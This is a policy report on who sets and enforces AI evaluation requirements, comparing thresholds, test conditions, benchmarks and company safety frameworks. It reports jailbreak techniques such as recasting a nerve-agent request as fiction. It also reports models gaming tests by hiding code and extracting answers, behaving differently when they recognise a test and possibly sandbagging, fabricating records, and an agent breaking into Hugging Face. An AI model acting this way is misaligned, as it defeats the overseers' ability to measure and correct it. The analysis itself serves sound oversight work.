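# Who sets and who enforces AI model evaluation requirements: a comparison of institutional designs

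## What an AI model evaluation is and which roles a regime must fill

An AI model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do despite its safeguards. Developers, government institutes and some private organisations run these tests before and after a model is released. Most of the policy debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These models might help a user carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or might act against the intentions of the people who run them.

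No single body is in charge of this testing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of it into law. The European Union has binding rules for the largest models, and some American states have their own laws. The US federal government has so far relied mostly on agreements. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord that six technology chief executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. These arrangements differ largely in who holds which power over the tests.

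### What evaluators test

A capability test measures whether a model can do a particular task, regardless of whether it would do so for an ordinary customer. An evaluator might put the model inside an isolated copy of a company network and count how many steps of a break-in it completes. Safeguards would interfere with this measurement, so developers often provide a version without them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes this as frequent practice at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

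Tests of safeguards are run with the model's protections switched on. The usual method is red-teaming, in which people search for ways to make a system misbehave, and the usual tool is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's guardrails. For example, a tester might ask for instructions for making a nerve agent. If the model refuses, the tester recasts the request as a scene in a novel, or splits it into harmless-looking pieces, and records whether the model still refuses and, if it doesn't, how much effort it took to break the refusal.

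Evaluations can also test a model's own conduct, meaning what it does with its abilities when nobody has asked it to do harm. In November 2026 Apollo Research, a private evaluator, began an assessment inside OpenAI of whether the company's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would catch them. Conduct is harder to score than capability because the final output may look fine. In an interview for AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was correct, and an evaluator who does not read the whole sequence of steps can miss a serious mistake.

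These tests support only limited conclusions. A model that completes the break-in has shown that it can, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have prompted it badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound. It adds that no approach yet exists for measuring the tendencies that would govern how an autonomous system uses its abilities in new situations. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies themselves decided how to respond to these inconclusive results.

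### Evaluation, audit, certification and licence

People use "verification", "audit" and "evaluation" interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers careful definitions. In that paper, verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computation it used in training. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the organisation's information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The paper applies "evaluation" to organisations as well as models, but this report uses it only for tests of a model.

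Suppose a company announces that its new model fell short of a dangerous level of hacking skill. An evaluation would test this by giving the model hacking tasks. An audit would check whether the company ran the test it had promised, on the version it actually released, and reported what it found. The auditor may also run new tests but doesn't have to. An audit also needs criteria to check against, and Brundage and colleagues concede that auditing cannot replace meaningful safety standards and strong incentives to comply with them.

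Conformity assessment, which comes from product law, is the procedure by which a maker shows, before sale, that a product meets legal requirements. Sometimes the maker can do this alone, and sometimes an accredited outside organisation (in the EU, a "notified body") must do it. Certification means issuing a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a named standard, often at the end of an audit or a conformity assessment.

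A licence is government permission without which an activity is unlawful. It can be required for releasing a model or, earlier, for training one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight should be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems. American policy has avoided licensing. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up voluntary government access to some models, and section 3(c) states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit.

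### Seven questions to ask of a regime

Any arrangement for testing AI models has to answer the following questions, if only by default.

1. Who decides which models it covers?
2. Who sets the test method and the pass mark?
3. Who runs the test?
4. Who pays for it?
5. Who sees the result?
6. Who judges the result?
7. Who can compel a test, a correction, a withdrawal or a fine?

In established industries, one body seldom does all of this. For car safety in the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal agency, writes the standards. Manufacturers test their own cars, at their own expense, and certify that they comply; no official approves a model before it goes on sale. The agency also runs crash tests, publishes the results, and can order a recall. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also crash-tests cars, using its own methods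 and pass marks. It cannot compel manufacturers to do anything, but a bad rating may reduce their sales. In Europe, a public authority must approve a type of car before anyone sells it. Both systems rely on crash tests but give the manufacturer and the state quite different powers.

In AI, the roles are separated in less familiar ways. CAISI chooses its methods and runs its tests, but its agreements with developers aim at what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what a bad result means for the release. The audience can also change while the other roles stay the same. In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The testing continued internally, but outside researchers and customers could no longer follow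 it.

Evaluators' funding and access deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. A private evaluator normally needs the developer's permission to work, and AP notes that the big companies can limit its access or drop it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient one. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Public funding has limits too. CAISI receives $10 million a year, which by AP's figures is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

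In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reproduces the publication terms of the Apollo assessment. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms give the public more than a government tester currently does, but not enough for a reader to check the work.

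### Thresholds and what they miss

A regime usually decides what it covers by setting a numerical threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a sharp cutoff, so any threshold is a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

A compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put the same figure into state law. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments)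 in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 10²⁶ operations.

Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can calculate training compute before training starts, so a duty can apply before a dangerous model exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes them as a way to pre-select models that may be dangerous for closer scrutiny, including capability tests. But training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, new architectures and more efficient algorithms among the things that raise capability without raising compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers can also stay under the threshold by distillation (training a smaller model on the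 outputs of a larger one), by fine-tuning an existing model, or by spreading a training run across reporting boundaries. It adds that the EU, the US and the UK rely on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. The same paper estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, and at that pace the tenfold gap between the European and American figures equals about 20 months of growth. The threshold therefore gradually covers models that are no longer at the frontier, while efficiency gains let capable models fall below it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) still defends compute and cost thresholds because they may be the only workable proxy until government agencies can evaluate models well. That argument is strongest for light duties such as registration,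 where covering a harmless model by mistake imposes little burden, and much weaker for a rule that could block a release.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as substantial help with a cyberattack, at which stronger safeguards or a halt must follow. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all build their safety frameworks, the written policies by which they manage such risks, around these thresholds. In those frameworks, the threshold determines what happens after a test. Order 14409 instead uses one to determine which models are covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of a classified benchmark, which models count as "covered frontier models". This is circular because someone must test a model to learn whether the testing arrangement applies to it. The benchmark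 also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model with alarming skill in biology but mediocre skill in hacking would not be covered. Any capability threshold also depends on tests that can miss an ability the model has.

Revenue thresholds exempt small firms. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, combines one with a cost threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover a system if the computing to train it cost over $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, that excludes any system in its first year on sale and any system that a company uses only internally. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach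 began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill's definitions would seem not to cover it.

### What "mandatory" can mean

Politicians who call for mandatory testing may mean any of four duties. A duty to test requires the developer to run evaluations, but the developer can still release a model that did badly. A duty to report tests requires the developer to show results to a regulator or the public, which may embarrass a careless company but does not prevent release. A duty to be tested by others requires the developer to give an outside evaluator access to the model. The fourth, a duty to pass, is the only one that makes release depend on the result.

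A regime can impose these duties separately. An American car maker must pass, since its cars must meet the federal standard, but no outsider has to test them before sale. A developer might have to admit government testers but remain free to ignore what they find.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals of late 2026, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any release. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government standards. FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards, and like MONITOR it leaves testing to independent verification organisations, which are government-licensed private bodies that would assess developers.

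The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, falls between requiring developers to have their models tested and requiring the models to pass. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer gives the NSA access before release, and the agency has 30 days, which it can extend by another 30. The developer generally has to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying, but may deploy without doing so if the government misses its deadline.

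Voluntary schemes can look stricter than they are. Hashim and colleagues write that the White House "set a December 31 deadline" for developers to hire external safety auditors. But the accord is voluntary, and according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies "agreed" to hire the auditors by that date.

The table compares the main regimes and bills on the seven questions and adds the duty each one imposes. "Verifiers" means independent verification organisations, and a dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues and MeriTalk do not specify in their accounts of the bills.

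| Regime | Decides coverage | Sets method | Runs test | Pays | Sees result | Judges | Can compel | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company's choice | Company | Nobody | None |
| California, New York laws | Legislature | Company | Company | Company | Public, partly | Company | Attorney general | Report |
| EU high-risk systems | EU law | Standards bodies | Maker, mostly | Maker | Authorities | Maker, mostly | National authorities | Pass |
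| EU general-purpose models | EU law | Company, mostly | Company | Company | Commission | Commission | Commission | Test |
| CAISI agreements | Both sides | CAISI | CAISI | Government | Both sides | Company | Nobody | None |
| Order 14409 | NSA director | Federal agencies | Federal agencies | Government | Government | NSA director | Nobody | None |
| White House accord | Signatories | Company | Company, auditor | Company | Company board | Company board | Nobody | None |
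| FRONTIER (bill) | — | — | Verifiers | — | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Be tested |
| MONITOR (bill) | — | — | Verifiers | — | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Pass |
| SAFE (draft bill) | — | Commerce | Commerce | — | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Pass |
| American AI Security (bill) | Commerce | — | NSA | — | NSA | NSA | — | Pass, mostly |

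## How the choice of test conditions changes the result

Whoever chooses the conditions of a test strongly influences its result. Two competent evaluators can test the same model for the same ability under different conditions, report honestly, and still disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. Rules often specify the danger to test for but let whoever runs the test choose the conditions.

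### What an evaluator has to choose

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so an evaluator who wants to set it a long task needs a harness. This is software that gives the model instructions and tools, carries out its commands and determines how much of its earlier work it can see. The evaluator also sets a computing budget, which limits how long the model can reason and how many attempts it gets. The third test condition is elicitation, the effort that staff put into prompts and tools before they conclude that the model lacks an ability.

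Suppose two teams test a model's hacking skill. One gives it only a command line and an hour. The other gives it standard security tools and a week, and rewrites the prompt whenever the model gets stuck. If the model breaks in only for the second team, both teams can still truthfully report that they tested for hacking.

The evaluator must also know which version of the model it is testing and whether the safeguards are on. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, includes a test of how often a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI states the safeguard condition only for Sol in this comparison. If Astra ran with its safeguards on, they would account for part of the improvement.

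### One model with three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task an AI model can handle. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the hours are human working time, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model runs for 12 hours.

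METR gets the number by fitting a curve. If t is the time a person needs for a task and h is the horizon, the model's chance of success is roughly

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. When a model solves nearly all the short tasks, the estimate of h depends on a handful of long ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66.

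GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem because it cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows to get a better result. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness.

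METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding those attempts gave about 71 hours, but the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 because several informative long tasks had no data left. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours.

Each treatment has some justification. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the work, but it might have been able to do it honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. And someone who wants to misuse a model may not care which rules it breaks. Suppose a law required stronger safeguards for models with a horizon above 40 hours, or one working week. The requirement would not apply to Sol at 11.3 hours, but it would at 71 or 270. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated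 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months in METR's original chart. At that rate, the scoring rule alone changes the result by the equivalent of about a year and a half of progress.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, reasonably, that Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend rather than on the test. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which means an evaluator partly influences the behaviour it scores.

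Harder tasks improve an evaluation only up to a point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and, according to Newsroom America, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. No automatic check could have scored that task, so more of the result now depends on who marks the work.

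### Two harnesses for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI's own products do.

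| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (score, cost to the nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter (score, cost to the nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

Reasoning effort affects scores a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, so a bigger budget can't explain the difference.

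OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between companies, but now publishes both results and labels the conditions for each.

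Both positions are sensible, but scores from different harnesses are not directly comparable. A widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web admits it also printed, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still far higher than Sol.

For a safety test, the Provider Adapter seems the better choice, since a person misusing the model would have the product's full features. But the developer would then have an incentive to favor a lower score, particularly if a higher one would oblige it to delay a release. OpenAI had a commercial reason to complain about a harness that made its model look weak at games, but a company has much less reason to complain about one that makes its model look weak at hacking.

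### Faulty tasks in two coding tests

An evaluator can settle all these conditions and still get a misleading score if the tasks are defective. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

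Those flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full set. The true share may be higher, since OpenAI audited only problems that its model had trouble solving. A model that failed all 82 could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The apparent slowdown in progress may therefore have been largely a limit of the test. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the original problems or fixes, which means their training data included some of the answers.

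OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

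If every broken task rejected correct answers, scores would be unlikely to get much past 70%. Since they reached 80.3%, some broken tasks must be letting models pass. The engineers found that weak tests, which accept incomplete fixes, were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The faults push scores both up and down, so a fixed allowance can't correct for them.

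OpenAI tracks coding ability under its safety framework, and it both audited the tests its own models took and decided when to abandon them. Its findings look sound. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* separately audited the whole set and put the unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, a narrower category than OpenAI's "broken". But no outside body had to approve either change of benchmark.

### Models that recognise a test

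Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, undermines a test if the model then acts differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort records of conversations and coding sessions into tests and real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each proprietary family did best. The choice of questions put to the models could shift a score by up to 0.08.

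Recognising a test need not change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they stated that they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five showed a compliance gap above 1 percent. These results give some reason not to dismiss every test. But Li and colleagues note that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so studies of what models state can miss part of the effect.

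A study that OpenAI published in November 2026 unexpectedly found that six models behaved worse in a test of whether they respect warnings than in similar real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, found a gap of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases, against 4.6–23.5% in real use.

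How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to explain much of this. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when their reasoning identified the purpose correctly, and in 22.8% when it misidentified it as testing resistance to malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. A test like this can rank models correctly even when all the scores misstate how well the models behave in real use. A developer comparing two versions can tolerate that error, but a legal pass mark depends on the scores themselves being accurate.

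The problem of models recognising tests is probably growing. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, and might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model too often stated that it was being tested. An evaluator can decline under a voluntary arrangement, but a mandatory scheme would have to specify whether the developer may release the model when the evaluator reaches no conclusion.

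### Fixed tests or required processes

A law that names the test, the harness and the pass mark lets a court check whether a company complied, but the named test may not stay suitable. A law that adopted SWE-Bench Pro in March 2026, on OpenAI's advice, would have required a test that OpenAI itself disowned later that year. OpenAI also warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Companies can fairly expect to know what the law requires of them, but publishing the tasks adds to the problem because published tasks get into training data. The EU delegates technical detail to harmonised standards, which bodies outside the legislature write and can revise. The NSA keeps the contents of its benchmark classified, so outsiders cannot scrutinise them.

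The alternative is to require "appropriate" testing and let the developer decide what that means. Such a rule stays usable as testing methods change, but a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. A company with a model like Sol could report 11.3 hours and cite METR's standard practice. A regulator who preferred 71 hours would have to rely on an estimate that METR itself called highly uncertain.

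A rule could specify how a developer tests a model without setting a required score. It could require the developer to test with safeguards both off and on, use a harness and budget at least as good as its customers have, have someone check the runs for cheating, and test again after a substantial change to the model. An inspector could verify all of this from records. Elicitation is harder to regulate because it has no natural stopping point. OpenAI gives automated auditors considerable computing power to search for misbehaviour, and these auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. A rule could set a minimum budget for such a search, but it couldn't ensure that the company searched imaginatively.

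A less demanding option is to disclose the test conditions. METR published its results under all three treatments of Sol's cheating, so readers can see how much depends on the choice. According to thezvi, Apollo's reports on OpenAI will also set out methods and limitations, including questions that Apollo couldn't assess. But under a private contract, disclosure can depend on the developer's consent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that the review did not alter its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A statute could give evaluators a right to publish without the developer's consent.

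Independent replication would catch errors that disclosure only makes visible. OpenAI was able to rerun the ARC games, and show how much two settings mattered, because ARC Prize had made some of the games public. Replicating a test of dangerous abilities is harder because the second evaluator also needs access to the model. If the model recognises the test, repeating it unchanged will produce the same error, so replicators would have to vary the conditions. Li and colleagues have released software that estimates how easily models can detect a given benchmark, and a rule could require evaluators to publish that estimate beside the score.

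These requirements work best for duties to test and to report. A duty to pass still needs someone to decide whether the evidence is good enough. With a model like Sol, that person would have to choose between three defensible numbers or, as METR did, consider evidence beyond them.

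## Safety frameworks that companies write and enforce themselves

Under a safety framework, employees of the company that built a model decide whether a test result is bad enough to hold it back. METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had published one. A few American states now require companies to follow their own frameworks, but the companies still choose most of the wording.

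### How a company binds itself

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets five criteria for the risks the company will track. A risk must be able to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be plausible, measurable, impossible with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

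OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each area. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from only a broad goal.

OpenAI then runs automated evaluations on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. It sets in advance the scores that would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. These scores are only part of the evidence that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews. The group also considers how far it trusts the tests, and can ask for a deeper investigation before it makes a recommendation.

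The decision determines which safeguards the company must have. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. Version 2 didn't list the safeguards for Critical models, but it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

The company can also amend any part of the framework, including the thresholds, so each rule is binding only until the company changes it.

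Anthropic relies less on fixed tests. Its first policy named particular evaluations, but since 2024 staff have had to argue that a model is far enough from a dangerous level. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. In it, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

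### Who decides, who can overrule and who can amend

| Framework | Makes the final decision | Can overrule it | Can amend the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No express power, but the board and the Trust must approve some reports | Board, after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Chief executive or a delegate | Board | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation |
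| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Google, internally | Google, internally | Google |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, elects some of the company's directors. The Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewer, but it cannot veto changes to the policy.

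OpenAI's board has a clearer power than Anthropic's to reverse a decision about a particular model, but below the board, OpenAI's chief executive has more control than Anthropic's. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can act without waiting for its advice. The executive who applies the framework can also approve changes to it, unless the board intervenes.

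Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) follows the same pattern of capability levels and protective measures. It adds a governance section, which the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls "thin". The review welcomes a higher security standard against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Google DeepMind commits to involving external parties "where required or appropriate", so it decides when to involve them unless a law requires it.

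### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the company's 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This applied regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

Anthropic explains the change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit to doing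 the latter on its own.

The argument has some force, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to act on it. Transformer titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

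Anthropic replaced the promise with narrower ones. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It can end this delay sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

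Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but this commits it to very little.

In that case, the company would probably rely on an argument about marginal risk, the danger its own model adds to what others already pose. If five companies sell models that give similar help to a bioweapon maker, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would change little, even though the five together pose a serious danger. As a safeguard, Anthropic requires both its board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report when such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that the reports are useful because they let Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even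 if the company decides to proceed. A government with the power to act could use that information.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, written a year earlier, lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are fairly strict, but the rule still lets a less careful company influence OpenAI's standard.

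### How OpenAI handled Astra

The first serious dispute over OpenAI's Critical threshold began in July 2026, after agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders argued that OpenAI had already crossed the threshold. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Fortune (2026) that the model involved looked "awfully like" it met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the same on a plain reading of the criteria. Neither could compel OpenAI to respond, and the company did not designate any model as Critical until September.

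OpenAI moved faster with Astra. After a few days of internal tests, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked this evidence and the Hugging Face breach to new work on monitoring and containment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

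On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. By then it had imposed a two-week pause on training for deployment and had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

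OpenAI can fairly claim that the framework changed its behaviour, since it delayed work, paid for extra monitoring and restricted a valuable product without an order from a regulator. But the company had left much undecided. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, yet Constantin found it still rewriting the text in August, after the warning about Astra. The September announcement contained both the verdict on Astra and the safeguards required for a Critical model. OpenAI therefore set the standard for its most dangerous class of model when it already had a model to assess against it.

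It is also unclear whether the partial pause satisfied the rule to "halt further development", because Version 2 doesn't specify whether the rule covers only the model in question or all training that might lead to something similar. Only OpenAI's executives and board had the authority to interpret the rule.

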